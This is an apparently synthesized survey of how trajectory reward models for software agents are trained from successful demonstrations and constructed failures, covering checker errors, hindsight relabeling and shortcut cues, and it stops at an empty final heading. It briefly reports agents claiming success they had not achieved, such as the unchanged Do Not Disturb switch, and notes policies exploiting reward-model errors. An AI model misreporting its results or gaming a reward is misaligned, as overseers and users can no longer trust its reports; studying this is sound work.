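# Reward models for language-model agents learned from successful trajectories

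## What a trajectory reward model is and when one is needed

A trajectory reward model reads a task instruction and the record of what a software agent did, then scores whether the agent completed the task. Developers use these models to train and steer language-model agents, which operate websites, desktop programs and other software on a user's behalf. These reward models matter most when no program can check a task's outcome. Many learn mainly from records of successful work, which researchers contrast with deliberately constructed failures.

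*ARMAP* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) gives an example from WebShop, a simulated online store. The agent must buy two Bluetooth speaker units for a soundbar, with 4-ohm impedance, 6 watts of power and a price below $50. In one record, it chooses a 4-ohm, 6-watt pair at $28.36 and clicks "Buy Now". In a second record, it buys a similar pair at $42.66 that comes only in 10-, 15- and 20-watt versions, and writes in its reasoning that the product meets the power requirement. Both records end with the same click and both prices are under the limit, but the reward model has to score the first record higher because only that purchase fulfils the instruction.

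### Terms and notation

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a screenshot or the text of a page, and issues an action, such as a click or a typed query. The model that chooses the actions is the policy. The ordered record of observations and actions on one task is the trajectory, and some records also include the agent's written reasoning. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, a trajectory *h* with *N* actions contains the actions a₁ to a_N and the observations o₀ to o_N. There is one more observation than there are actions, because the agent sees the starting screen before it does anything. The reward model R takes the instruction *x* and the trajectory and returns a reward:

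r = R(x, h)

In the shopping task, *x* is the request for speakers, the product page is one of the observations, and the click on "Buy Now" is the last action. Systems differ in what they put into *h*. The model trained in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reads only the instruction and a sequence of screen images, without the agent's actions or reasoning, so that it can score agents built in quite different ways.

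An observation does not show the full state of the environment. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that use graphical interfaces, includes files, databases, application memory and network state in the hidden state, of which a screenshot shows only some effects.

An environment checker is a program that inspects the final state or the agent's answer and decides whether the task succeeded. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the checkers read files and application settings inside a virtual machine. WebShop computes a score by comparing the purchased product with the request. A real online shop provides no such score, so training an agent there requires another source of reward.

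### Why checkers are missing or wrong

Somebody has to write a checker for each task, and the work is hard to reuse. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeekJudge* that a rule reads an application's internal state through its layout or programming interfaces, so each new application needs its own parser, which can break when the application changes version. Stored answers also go out of date, for example when a task asks for a company's chief executive and the company appoints a new one. An instruction such as drawing a picture has unlimited acceptable results, so no rule can list them.

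Benchmarks with professionally written checkers already show these problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. A year later Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 trajectories that five benchmarks had marked as failures, with two language models as annotators and two groups of people reviewing 104 of the cases. They found 15.3% of the failure verdicts wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. The errors fell unevenly:

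| Benchmark | What the checker reads | Failures audited | Valid success rejected | Task broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of machine and applications | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web address, page state | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual checks | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in a business database | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer against a stored reference | 23 | 0 | 5 |

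In one of the broken AssistantBench tasks, the agent ran into a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA. The rejected successes on OSWorld have a different cause. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited the revised version of OSWorld and describe several in *Agentic Reward Modeling*. One task asks the agent to switch the Chrome browser to Korean. The agent did so with shell commands, but the checker was written for a different method and marked the attempt as a failure. Another task asks the agent to rename a photograph of Mount Hua after the mountain. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not on the list of permitted names.

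Dong's team sampled only failures, so their audit doesn't measure how often checkers pass bad work. Cui and colleagues checked every trajectory that the OSWorld scripts had passed in their runs and found none that had been passed wrongly. WebArena's checks are looser. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, its text matching ignores irrelevant material around a correct answer and accepts an empty reply when the right answer is "N/A".

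Checkers are still a reasonable choice where they exist. WorkArena's checkers made no detected errors in 24 cases, probably because its tasks end in well-defined database fields. Wan and colleagues compared a checker with a language-model judge on about 1,000 trajectories, and the two agreed on roughly 93% of them. People who re-examined the 71 disagreements without knowing which verdict was which sided more often with the judge. The main argument for a learned reward is that it can cover the many applications and open-ended requests for which nobody has written a checker or could keep one up to date.

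### Inferring a reward from good behaviour

Recordings of good work often exist for tasks that have no checker. A demonstration is a trajectory that researchers assume is successful, whether it comes from a person, an expert or a strong agent. The training set of Song and colleagues includes 22,625 tasks that people carried out on ordinary computers.

The simplest way to use demonstrations is imitation, which trains a policy to repeat the recorded action in each recorded situation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour the best thing to do, then uses that reward to train a policy. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, present this as a way to handle tasks that lack a reward function, since people can often show what they want, as in driving a car,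 when they cannot write it down as a formula. A learned reward can also score trajectories that no demonstrator produced, such as those an agent generates during training.

The difficulty is that good behaviour alone leaves the reward almost entirely open. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, called this degeneracy: a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the plainest instance. Suppose the agent receives the same reward *c* at every step, and a reward one step later counts for a fraction γ of its value, with γ between 0 and 1. The total is then

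c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ)

whatever the agent does. Every behaviour is optimal, the expert's included. Watching the expert in more environments does not help, since the constant reward fits those observations as well.

A trajectory reward model that learns only from successes has the same escape. The function R(x, h) = 1 labels every demonstration correctly and would also accept the 20-watt speakers. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer the reward that best separates the observed policy from worse ones, and trajectory reward models get the same contrast from failed trajectories. For an instruction *x* with a success h⁺ and a failure h⁻, training asks for

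R(x, h⁺) > R(x, h⁻)

which no constant can satisfy.

One such pair rules out the constant reward but few others. In the shopping example, the correct speakers are also cheaper, so a reward that preferred low prices would rank the two records correctly. Ruling out that reward requires pairs in which the successful purchase is the more expensive one. Amin and Singh prove a related result for the classical problem: observing the agent in well-chosen further environments can remove the ambiguity between substantively different rewards, leaving only the constant reward and harmless changes of scale. The choice of failures therefore determines much of what a trajectory reward model learns. Public collections contain few failures, so researchers synthesize them by altering the actions, the instruction or the whole trajectory, or they compare successes with the learning agent's own attempts, as in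 adversarial training against experts.

Most of these systems train a scorer to tell success from failure, without assuming that the demonstrator maximized anything. This makes them inverse reinforcement learning only in a loose sense, though they also learn from good behaviour and share the classical problem's main gap.

### Trained models, prompted judges and the unit of scoring

A general language or vision-language model can judge trajectories without any training data if it is prompted with written criteria and perhaps a few examples. Chen and colleagues compared such a prompted judge with a trained reward model on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, where a small agent scored 9.6 without help. Choosing among the agent's attempts with a prompted judge of 70 billion parameters raised the score to 16.0, while their trained reward model of 3 billion parameters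 raised it to 20.0. With tree search instead of simple selection, the scores were much closer, at 26.5 with the prompted judge and 28.3 with the trained model. The trained model's results also depended partly on the 70-billion-parameter model, which had generated its training data.

Prompting a larger model does not reliably produce a better judge. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that prompted judges of very different sizes agreed with checkers 68% to 70% of the time, while training raised a small judge to 74%. That judge learned from checker verdicts and can operate the live software, so the result supports training judges in general but doesn't show how well a judge can learn from demonstrations alone.

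A reward model can score a whole trajectory, which gives an outcome reward, or each step, which gives a step reward, also called a process reward. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models, defines both as labels of 0 or 1, for the success of the trajectory and the correctness of each step. In the failed speaker purchase, the outcome reward is 0, while step rewards could mark a sensible search as correct and the click on the wrong product as the error. Step rewards are useful in training because typical trajectories have 50 to 200 steps, according to Hu and colleagues, and a single 0 at the end doesn't show which step to change.

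The two kinds of score can also differ for good reasons. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends reporting process and outcome separately because a website may block an agent that did everything right, and an agent may reach the goal by an unexpected but valid path.

### What the score is for

Developers use the reward in three ways, each with different requirements. In filtering, they keep the trajectories that score above a threshold and train a policy on them. The policy is trained to imitate any failed trajectory that passes the filter, so precision, the share of accepted trajectories that succeeded, matters more than catching every success.

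In best-of-N selection, the agent tries the same task N times and the system keeps the attempt with the highest score. Only the order of the scores within one task matters, so a reward model that scores all attempts at hard tasks too low can still pick the right one.

Reinforcement learning is the most demanding use of a trajectory reward model. The policy attempts tasks, the reward model scores the attempts, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Because the policy keeps changing, the reward model must score behaviour that its training data doesn't cover, and the policy can learn to exploit any error that raises its score.

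### Is judging easier than doing?

All three uses rest on the premise, stated by Chen and colleagues, that evaluation is easier than generation in most agent tasks. To buy the right speakers, for example, an agent must search, compare products and make a series of correct clicks, whereas judging the purchase only requires checking the product page against the list of conditions.

Cui and colleagues tested the premise with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in both roles. As the agent, it completed 55.9% of the tasks on the revised OSWorld and 62.1% on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. As the verifier of such attempts, it was right 83.1% and 93.1% of the time, and it needed fewer steps than it did as the agent. The gap is real but smaller than it looks, because a verdict has only two possible values and a verifier that accepted every desktop trajectory would have been right at least 55.9%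 of the time. This verifier could also run commands and click through the live system after the agent had finished, which a model that reads only a stored record cannot do.

Judging a trajectory is no easier than producing one when both require the same knowledge and the model lacks it. For example, the reward model of Chen and colleagues failed on a ScienceWorld task that asks the agent to find the animals with the longest and shortest life spans, because it did not know how long dragonflies and chipmunks live. More training or a larger model could fix this.

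Neither can make up for a decisive fact missing from the record. Cui and colleagues describe an agent that had to switch on "Do Not Disturb" on an Ubuntu desktop. It opened the notification panel, where the switch was visibly off, and tried to click the switch. The panel closed, the next screenshot showed an ordinary desktop, and the agent reported success. No screenshot showed the switch after the click. A verifier with access to the machine reopened the panel and found the switch still off. The screenshots could have looked the same if the click had worked, and R(x, h) must give identical records the same score. At best, it can return the probability of success given the record.

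How often this happens depends on the software. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of web applications that coding agents build and modify, annotators checked 300 test runs by a browser agent. They could not label 39 of them (13%) from the screenshots and recorded actions alone and had to open the application. The benchmark's automatic evaluator matched their labels exactly on 38.5% of those 39 runs and 95.0% of the rest, although some of the disagreement came from the browser agent's navigation errors.

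Inspecting the live system after the agent stops is no longer possible for most demonstrations, because a stored recording contains the screens but not the machine that produced them. Wang and colleagues note that even replaying the actions may not restore the final state, since unsaved edits and open dialogs can differ in the replay.

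## Collecting successful trajectories and writing instructions that fit them

A positive example for a trajectory reward model is an instruction paired with a trajectory that fulfils it. Researchers can start with an instruction and have a person or an agent carry it out, or start with a trajectory and write an instruction that fits it. People usually complete the task, but their time is expensive. Agents are cheaper but often do something other than the instructed task, so several groups now keep the agent's trajectory and replace the instruction.

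### Recordings of people

The human demonstrations in Song and colleagues' training set come from AgentNet, a public dataset that Wang, Wang and colleagues describe in *OpenCUA* (2025). Annotators installed a tool on their own computers that ran in the background and recorded the screen, the mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, which lists the elements on the screen as text. They worked from a list of about 200 applications and websites and submitted each recording with an instruction describing its goal. Tasks average 18.6 steps, and the team rejected any with fewer than five.

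A raw recording contains thousands of mouse and keyboard events. The AgentNet software merges them into clicks, scrolls and typed text, pairs each action with a frame from just before it, and adds a frame after the final action. According to *CUA-Suite* (2026), such sparse screenshots lose the visual feedback between actions. A reward model trained on these screenshots would miss a confirmation message that appeared and faded between two frames. The CUA-Suite collection includes 55 hours of continuous video of people using software.

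Reviewers checked every AgentNet task by hand and graded it for clarity of goal, diversity and complexity. The human recordings may still contain wrong clicks. Earlier projects had asked annotators for flawless demonstrations, but Wang and colleagues dropped that requirement because agents also need examples of mistakes and their correction. They later used a language model to flag the mistaken steps and rewrite vague goals more precisely. Wrong clicks do little harm to an outcome reward if the person eventually finished the task, but they would mislead a step reward that counted every human action as correct.

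Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, set a stricter standard for the web demonstrations used to build their step-scoring model. Their annotators took a three-hour course, partly on how an agent's browsing differs from a person's, then wrote instructions at three levels of difficulty and carried them out. Ten reviewers removed vague instructions and any trajectory they could not reproduce. Reproducing a demonstration is good evidence that it works, though later changes to the website could break it.

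Annotators often invent the tasks themselves. For the more than 10,000 demonstrations in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), they designed everyday tasks, such as drafting a document, across 87 open-source applications. People who choose their own tasks probably choose ones they already know how to do. In *OS-Genesis*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that the instructions in human data varied widely but the actions did not, which they attributed to people relying on familiar routines. A reward model trained on such data has few examples of the unusual but valid routes an agent may take.

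Agent trajectories cover more of those routes, but many of the trajectories are failures. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that several of these projects used, completed only 14% to 20% of WebArena's tasks. Training pipelines that keep only the successes discard 60% to 75% of what they collect. They also need a way to tell which attempts succeeded, but the tasks that most need a learned reward have no checker.

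### Hindsight relabeling

Hindsight relabeling replaces the instruction an agent was following with one that describes what the agent in fact did. The idea comes from hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method for training goal-directed agents by reinforcement learning. Sumers, Marino and colleagues set out the formal version in *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023). Each goal *g* has a test f_g, which returns 1 for states that fulfil the goal and 0 for all others. The agent receives *g*, acts, and ends in a state s_T. Early in training it almost always fails, so f_g(s_T) = 0 and the attempt earns no reward. A relabeling function *m* then takes the final state and returns a goal which that state does fulfil:

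g′ = m(s_T), so that f_g′(s_T) = 1

The same trajectory is now a success for g′. If a robot arm was supposed to push a block to one spot but pushed it to another, *m* only has to return the block's position.

*m* is much harder to define when instructions are in ordinary language. No formula turns a final state into a sentence, and many sentences fit the same state. An agent holding a banana has fulfilled both "Lift a banana" and "Lift something yellow". Sumers and colleagues therefore used a vision-language model as the relabeling function. In a simulated house, their agent followed the instruction to lift an object about 10,000 times, and the model named the object in each final image. Only 54.7% of its answers contained the name that the test instructions would use. After imitation training on these labels, the agent lifted the requested object 64.4% of the time, up from 7.1%. An agent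 trained on perfect labels reached 97.9%, so the labeling errors lowered the success rate by about a third.

Language relabeling has mostly been used to enlarge fixed datasets for training policies, as *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes before applying it to a robot's failures during training. A reward model is probably more sensitive than a policy to errors in the relabeled instructions. A policy can learn useful clicks from a trajectory whose instruction is slightly wrong, because most of the clicks would be the same under the correct instruction. But a reward model has to learn whether the trajectory matches the instruction, so a wrong instruction trains it on a mismatched pair labeled as a match.

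For software agents, the final state may also not contain enough information to write an instruction. Users can request an answer in words or some action along the way, so the relabeling model needs the whole trajectory as input.

### ARMAP's three stages

Chen and colleagues produced the positive half of ARMAP's training data by relabeling trajectories, without human annotators. A language model (mainly Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters) first proposes an instruction based on an observation from the environment and a few example tasks. An agent tries to carry it out. The language model then reads the finished trajectory and writes a new instruction that matches what the agent accomplished. The original instruction is still useful because an agent with a goal acts more coherently than one that clicks at random, even if it misses the goal.

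One of the rewriting prompts for ScienceWorld has the model reconstruct the task description from the agent's exchange with the environment. Another has it add details to an existing description. In that prompt's example, the task is to grow an apple, and the added detail is that this will require growing several plants and cross-pollinating them.

This pipeline yielded 2,436 pairs for WebShop and 4,064 for ScienceWorld, each made up of a relabeled success and a deliberately failed counterpart. Generating the data took only about 2,700 tokens (fragments of words) per WebShop pair and about 600 per ScienceWorld pair. The agent that produces the trajectories doesn't need to be strong. Chen and colleagues trained reward models on ScienceWorld data from generators of different sizes and used each reward model to choose among attempts by the same 8-billion-parameter agent. The agent scored 35.7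 with data from the 70-billion-parameter generator, 34.7 with data from a 3.8-billion-parameter generator, and 29.9 with no reward model. Relabeling should make weak generators usable, since even a weak agent's trajectory accomplishes something that an instruction can describe.

The amount of data mattered more. With 4% of the ScienceWorld pairs (about 160), the same agent scored 29.3, and the reward model no longer helped.

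Chen and colleagues do not describe checking the new instruction against the trajectory. One of their printed training examples suggests that such a check would help. The instruction is to focus on a jug in the greenhouse and then move it to a green box in the kitchen, but the positive trajectory ends after the agent focuses on the jug, with no move to the kitchen. The printed trajectory may be shortened, but if it is complete, the reward model was trained to treat half of the task as a success.

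### Checking the new instruction

AgentHER adds a check of this kind, although Ding uses the resulting data to train agents, not reward models. The pipeline starts from failed trajectories, including 3,000 from WebArena, and drops those with serious flaws such as invented observations or contradictory reasoning. A language model then lists what the agent achieved, using only facts from the observations. GPT-4o-mini turns this list into a new instruction, which has to read like a real request and be about as complex as the original.

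A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, then checks the proposed instruction against the full trajectory. It is prompted to accept the instruction only if the observations clearly support every claim in it. If either model's confidence is too low, GPT-4o-mini tries again, up to three attempts in total. The pipeline accepted 71.5% of the WebArena failures. A fallback rule also accepts some instructions that only the first model supported.

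To measure label quality, Ding had three doctoral students judge whether each trajectory correctly and completely demonstrated its new instruction, and used the majority judgment. The students saw neither the models' confidence scores nor the original instruction. The second benchmark, ToolBench, consists of tasks that an agent solves by calling online services.

| Relabeled pairs | Valid on WebArena | Valid on ToolBench |
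|---|---|---|
| Accepted by one model | 94.1% of 169 | 92.3% of 168 |
| Accepted by one model run twice | 95.6% of 142 | 94.0% of 138 |
| Accepted by two different models | 97.1% of 137 | 96.0% of 132 |
| Rejected | 38.7% of 31 | 35.8% of 32 |

Ding concludes that the improvement comes from the second model's independence. The results on both benchmarks are consistent with this, but the counts are small, with about four invalid pairs compared with ten on WebArena. The confidence threshold has a clearer effect. Without it, 15.0% of the accepted pairs were invalid, and a 7-billion-parameter agent trained on the data completed 22.3% of unseen WebArena tasks instead of 26.5%. The threshold also discards some good data, since more than a third of the rejected pairs were valid.

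The check can still pass an instruction that describes more than the agent achieved, and one of Ding's examples appears to be such a case. The user wanted a list of the open issues in a GitLab project that were assigned to them and had not been updated for 30 days, with their labels. The agent opened a page with 11 open issues, applied a filter that kept the 8 updated within the last 30 days, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". Ding classifies this as a search in which nothing met the condition. But the counts in the trajectory show that the filter had removed three issues, which were the ones the user wanted.

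Both models accepted a new instruction that asks for all open issues with their labels and dates. The page did show this information, but the agent's answer left it out. Here is that instruction between two alternatives for the same trajectory:

| Instruction | How well it fits | What the pair teaches a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| "How many of my open issues were updated in the last 30 days?" | Accurate: the filter returned 8, and the answer gives that number | To compare the date condition with the filter, and the question with the answer |
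| "List all my open issues with their labels and last-updated dates." | Over-claims: the answer has no list, labels or dates | To count information as delivered once it has appeared on a screen |
| "Open the project's issues page." | True but trivial | To recognize the page and ignore the filter and the answer |

The over-claiming instruction is the most harmful because the trajectory is labeled a success even though it doesn't fulfill the instruction. A reward model trained on many such pairs would accept agents that find the right page but give the user an incomplete answer. The trivial instruction is correctly labeled, but almost any trajectory that visits the page would satisfy it, so it doesn't train the reward model to check conditions.

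Relabeling thousands of trajectories also makes the conditions that agents find hardest to meet rare among the positive examples, and no check of individual pairs can catch this. In Ding's second example, the user asked for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that was open after 9 p.m. on Sundays and had a vegan menu. The agent found none with a star. The new instruction asks for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, and for its rating and opening hours. It fairly describes what the agent did, but it drops the requirements for a Michelin star and late opening. Overlooking one condition among several is also the most common error that Chen and colleagues report for their own reward model. Relabeling could contribute to this error, but they did not test whether it does.

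### Running the rewritten task

In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) also have a language model write an alternative task that a failed trajectory would fulfil. They go further than asking a second model by having the agent attempt the alternative task afresh, and roughly half of the failures turn into passes. BREW uses the results to write a knowledge base that the agent consults in later tasks, so it provides no direct evidence about reward models.

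The agent failed more of the rewritten tasks than one might expect, given that in principle it had already done each one once. Either many of the new instructions described something the agent had not done, or the agent could not repeat its behaviour on request. BREW's results do not distinguish between these explanations. If inaccurate instructions are common, relabeling without any check would produce many bad positives.

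A second run also helps reward modeling because the new trajectory contains only steps that the agent took towards the new task, whereas a relabeled one still contains detours towards the abandoned goal, such as the date filter on the GitLab page. But a second run requires a working copy of the environment and a way to grade the new attempt. BREW's grader marks each run as correct or incorrect. For tasks without a checker, somebody or something must again decide whether the agent succeeded.

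### Exploring first and writing tasks afterwards

ARMAP starts from an instruction that a model writes after seeing a screen or a text description, and such instructions may require things the software cannot do. Reverse task synthesis starts from the software instead. In OS-Genesis, a program works through the buttons, menus and other elements of phone applications and websites, using GPT-4o only when a field needs text. The program records each action with screenshots from before and after.

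GPT-4o turns each of these records into a low-level instruction, such as "click the dropdown to display options". It then infers a broader task that this single interaction could serve, such as configuring the application's settings. Finally, GPT-4o acts as the agent and attempts the whole broader task. The trajectory that enters the dataset comes from this new attempt, which can fail.

Sun and colleagues deal with failures using a "trajectory reward model", which is GPT-4o prompted to act as a judge. It is given the instruction, the history of actions and the last three screenshots, and it scores the trajectory from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence (whether the actions follow a logical order). The scores agree fairly well with those of human annotators, with rank correlations of 0.81 for phone tasks and 0.80 for web tasks, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. For anything that happened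 before the last three screenshots, the judge has only the written history.

Sun and colleagues do not use the scores to discard failures. They train on every trajectory, and draw each one with a probability proportional to its score:

P(gᵢ) = Rᵢ / (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)

A trajectory with a score of 5 appears five times as often as one with a score of 1. This makes sense for training an agent, since an incomplete attempt still contains many sensible clicks. Selecting positive examples for a reward model would instead require a score threshold, and the selection would then depend on GPT-4o's judgement of success.

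Exploring the software before writing instructions seems to produce better tasks for agents to learn from. Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 OS-Genesis trajectories, and it completed 17.4% of AndroidWorld tasks. The same model completed 9.8% when trained instead on 1,500 trajectories for tasks that GPT-4o had proposed without exploring. OS-Genesis instructions also worked better than human-written ones when GPT-4o carried out both, partly because the human instructions did not always suit the state of the application. Trajectories in which people did the tasks themselves were still the best training data.

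Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *HATS* that random exploration wastes most of its effort, with trivial actions such as opening a menu or tapping "back" making up over 70% of the resulting traces. The data contain few of the actions that agents get wrong, such as tapping a plus icon that does different things on different screens, or a button that works only after some earlier step. When such actions do occur, an instruction written in one go often omits the context needed to repeat them.

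Their remedy combines replay with a more selective search. A model picks a meaningful stretch *A* from an exploration and writes an instruction for it. An agent follows the instruction from the same starting point, which produces a new sequence *B*. The pipeline then calculates what share of the original actions the new sequence recovers:

R(A, B) = (actions in A with an equivalent in B) / (actions in A)

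If the share is below 0.7, or the run fails, the model adds missing context to the instruction and the agent tries again, until the instruction passes or the agent reaches the attempt limit. The dataset stores the instruction with *B*, the trajectory the agent produced by following it. The search also receives a reward of 1 / (R + 0.01), which is about 1 for a perfect replay and about 3.8 when a quarter of the actions reappear. Exploration therefore returns to the parts of the software where instructions are hardest to get right.

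In a test on part of AndroidWorld, the average share rose from 0.26 with a single attempt at the instruction to 0.40 after three rounds of revision, and the success rate of agents trained on the data rose from 16.0% to 23.1%. The first round brought no improvement. Even the final average is far below 0.7, which suggests that plausible instructions often fail to reproduce the behaviour they describe.

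Shao and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter model scores 22.6% on AndroidWorld when trained on HATS data and 11.3% when trained on the same number of OS-Genesis trajectories. The 11.3% comes from their own reproduction. Sun and colleagues reported 15.2% for the same model, so the true advantage of HATS may be smaller.

HATS uses its trajectories to train agents, and its acceptance rule would need an additional check before they could serve as positive examples for a reward model. The rule measures the share of the original actions that the agent repeated, weighting all actions equally. A replay that recovers nine of ten actions but omits the final click on "Save" scores 0.9 and could enter the dataset as a success.

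## Making failed trajectories to contrast with the successful ones

Public collections of computer-use trajectories contain mostly successes because their builders gathered them to train agents by imitation. Song and colleagues note that the few failures rarely come with a record of when and why the attempt went wrong. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 trajectories from a trained agent in a simulated household. They discarded the failures, which made up less than 3%, and had a language model invent new ones.

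A synthesized failure needs a correct label. It should also resemble a success in everything except the failure, because otherwise the reward model can learn another difference as a shortcut. Suppose every failed shopping trajectory in a training set contains an error message and no successful one does. A model that only detects error messages labels the whole set correctly without using the instruction, but it will also accept any wrong purchase that produces no error message.

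### Changing the actions

In ARMAP, Chen and colleagues keep the instruction and change some of the actions in the successful trajectory, then perform the new actions in the environment and record what happens. In the speaker example, the agent opens the listing for the 20-watt speakers and buys them. For ScienceWorld, they give a language model the instruction and the successful trajectory, and prompt it to write a different trajectory that obeys the rules of the environment but misses some of the task's requirements. In the prompt's example, the task concerns apple plants that grow outside. The agent opens the door to the outside in the successful trajectory and goes into the kitchen in the failed one.

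The label's accuracy depends on the model doing what the prompt asks, and Chen and colleagues describe no separate check that it does. A changed action can be harmless. If the agent opens another seller's listing for 4-ohm, 6-watt speakers at $35, the purchase still fulfils the instruction, but the training pair would label it a failure.

Some of the edited trajectories are also easy to recognize for the wrong reasons. In the ScienceWorld pair about the jug, the failed agent connects a painting to the kitchen and then tries to connect itself to a bathtub, which the environment rejects as an unknown action. The successful trajectory contains nothing so odd, so a reward model could tell the two apart by detecting nonsensical actions. In the speaker pair, the difference is subtler. Both thoughts printed for the failed purchase begin with "I think", while neither thought printed for the successful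 one does. One example can't establish a pattern, but a reward model that reads the agent's reasoning could easily learn to rely on a habit of wording that human reviewers would miss.

Chen and colleagues give some evidence that their model learned more than the obvious cue in one domain. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. Their sample failure ends with "= 4", so a model could learn to read only the last number. But in two of the cases they show, the trained model preferred correct solutions to ones that ended with a false "= 24". They chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often the model does this.

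*UI-Genie* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) edits successful phone trajectories mechanically, without prompting a language model. It cuts a trajectory off at an intermediate step, replaces a segment with actions from another task in the same application, or adds unnecessary steps after the task is done. The failure labels are correct only if these edits actually make the task fail. Cutting off the speaker purchase before the click on "Buy Now" certainly produces a failure, but cutting off a document task just before the agent closes the window may not. Adding steps is the most doubtful edit, since browsing after the purchase doesn't undo it. Labeling that trajectory a failure makes sense for judging whether the agent stopped at the right time, but an outcome reward should still count the purchase as a success.

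These edits also leave traces. Truncated trajectories are short, and a borrowed segment can start on a screen that the previous action could not have produced. The added steps help with the length problem because they make some failures longer than the successes.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) controls for such traces more deliberately in Plan-RewardBench, a test set for reward models that judge tool-using agents. To make some of the failures, a language model takes one of the best trajectories and slightly changes the text that the agent shows the user, leaving the recorded tool calls and their outputs as they were. In the speaker example, the agent might make the same purchase but tell the user that the speakers are rated at 10 watts. The original and edited trajectories then have nearly the same length and format. This method produces only a narrow range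 of errors, because an edit that preserves every tool call can't make the agent buy the wrong thing.

### Changing the instruction

Song and colleagues keep the trajectory and replace the instruction, a method they call adversarial instruction translation. They start with a valid segment, a short sequence of screens and actions from a demonstration. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, then writes an instruction that is plausible in the same interface but that the segment does not fulfil. It must also give a brief justification and a reference step, where the mismatch first becomes evident.

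For the successful speaker purchase, the false instruction might ask for 8-ohm speakers. The search for soundbar speakers fits both instructions, so the reference step would be the click on the 4-ohm listing. Song and colleagues use the justifications and reference steps to train the model to detect errors and identify the steps where they occur.

This method can turn a success into a negative example if the synthesized instruction happens to be true of the trajectory, as "buy a pair of 4-ohm speakers for under $60" would be. Hindsight relabeling has the opposite risk, because an instruction that claims too much turns a failure into a positive example. Song and colleagues checked the synthesized pairs by hand and kept only the good ones. They report that 100% of a selected subset passed a human audit, but not how large the subset was or how they selected it. Even if 50 randomly chosen pairs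 all passed, for example, the error rate could still be about 6%.

On the part of the test built from human Ubuntu recordings, GPT-5.2's scores as a prompted judge imply that it accepted about 11 of the 100 failures, though the same model had presumably written the false instructions for them. Some of the mismatches may be subtle, or a few of the labels may be wrong.

The resulting dataset, ExeVR-53k, combines false instructions with real failures. Besides AgentNet, it draws on ScaleCUA, a public collection of interactions with desktop, phone and web software, and on attempts by 30 agents at OSWorld tasks.

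| Source | Tasks | Trajectories | Who acted | Success rate | Origin of the failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentNet | 23,000 | 23,000 | People | 50% | False instructions |
| ScaleCUA | 7,000 | 7,000 | Agents, with human evaluation | 50% | False instructions |
| OSWorld | 361 | 23,000 | 30 agents | 32% | Attempts that the checker failed |

By these figures, the dataset contains about 15,000 synthesized failures and slightly more real ones. The real ones cover far fewer tasks, with an average of 64 attempts at each.

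Changing the instruction removes every shortcut that lies in the trajectory. For a trajectory *h* with a true instruction *x* and a false one *x′*, training asks for

R(x, h) > R(x′, h)

A reward model that looks only at the trajectory gives it the same score whether it is paired with a true or a false instruction, so it can't separate the two pairs. Odd actions and abrupt cuts no longer help predict the label, because the same competent recording could appear with either one. The remaining shortcut is the style of the instructions. GPT-5.2 wrote the false ones, while the true ones came with the original datasets, so a reward model could learn to tell the two styles apart.

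ARMAP's pairs have the opposite weakness. Success and failure share an instruction, so its style gives nothing away, but a reward that looks only at the trajectory can pass. Combining the two methods would close both gaps. Let *x* be the request for 6-watt speakers and *h* the purchase that fulfils it, and let *x′* be a request for 20-watt speakers and *h′* the purchase that fulfils that. Each purchase is a success for its own instruction and a failure for the other, so training can ask for

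R(x, h) > R(x, h′) and R(x′, h′) > R(x′, h)

Suppose the reward is the sum of a score for the instruction and a score for the trajectory, R(x, h) = f(x) + g(h). The first condition then requires g(h) > g(h′) and the second requires g(h′) > g(h), so this reward cannot satisfy both. A reward model can satisfy both only by comparing the purchase with the request. Neither Chen's team nor Song's describes pairing its data this way, although hindsight relabeling could supply the second instruction with little effort.

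These failures are harder to detect when the false instruction is closer to the true one. If an agent bought speakers, the reward model could easily reject a request for headphones as a mismatch, but it would have to read the product page to check a request for 8-watt speakers. *MagicGUI-RMS* (2026), a reward system for agents that use graphical interfaces, classes mismatches between tasks as moderately difficult. Its hard failures are actions that look plausible on the screen but break a rule.

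### Having a model write the whole failure

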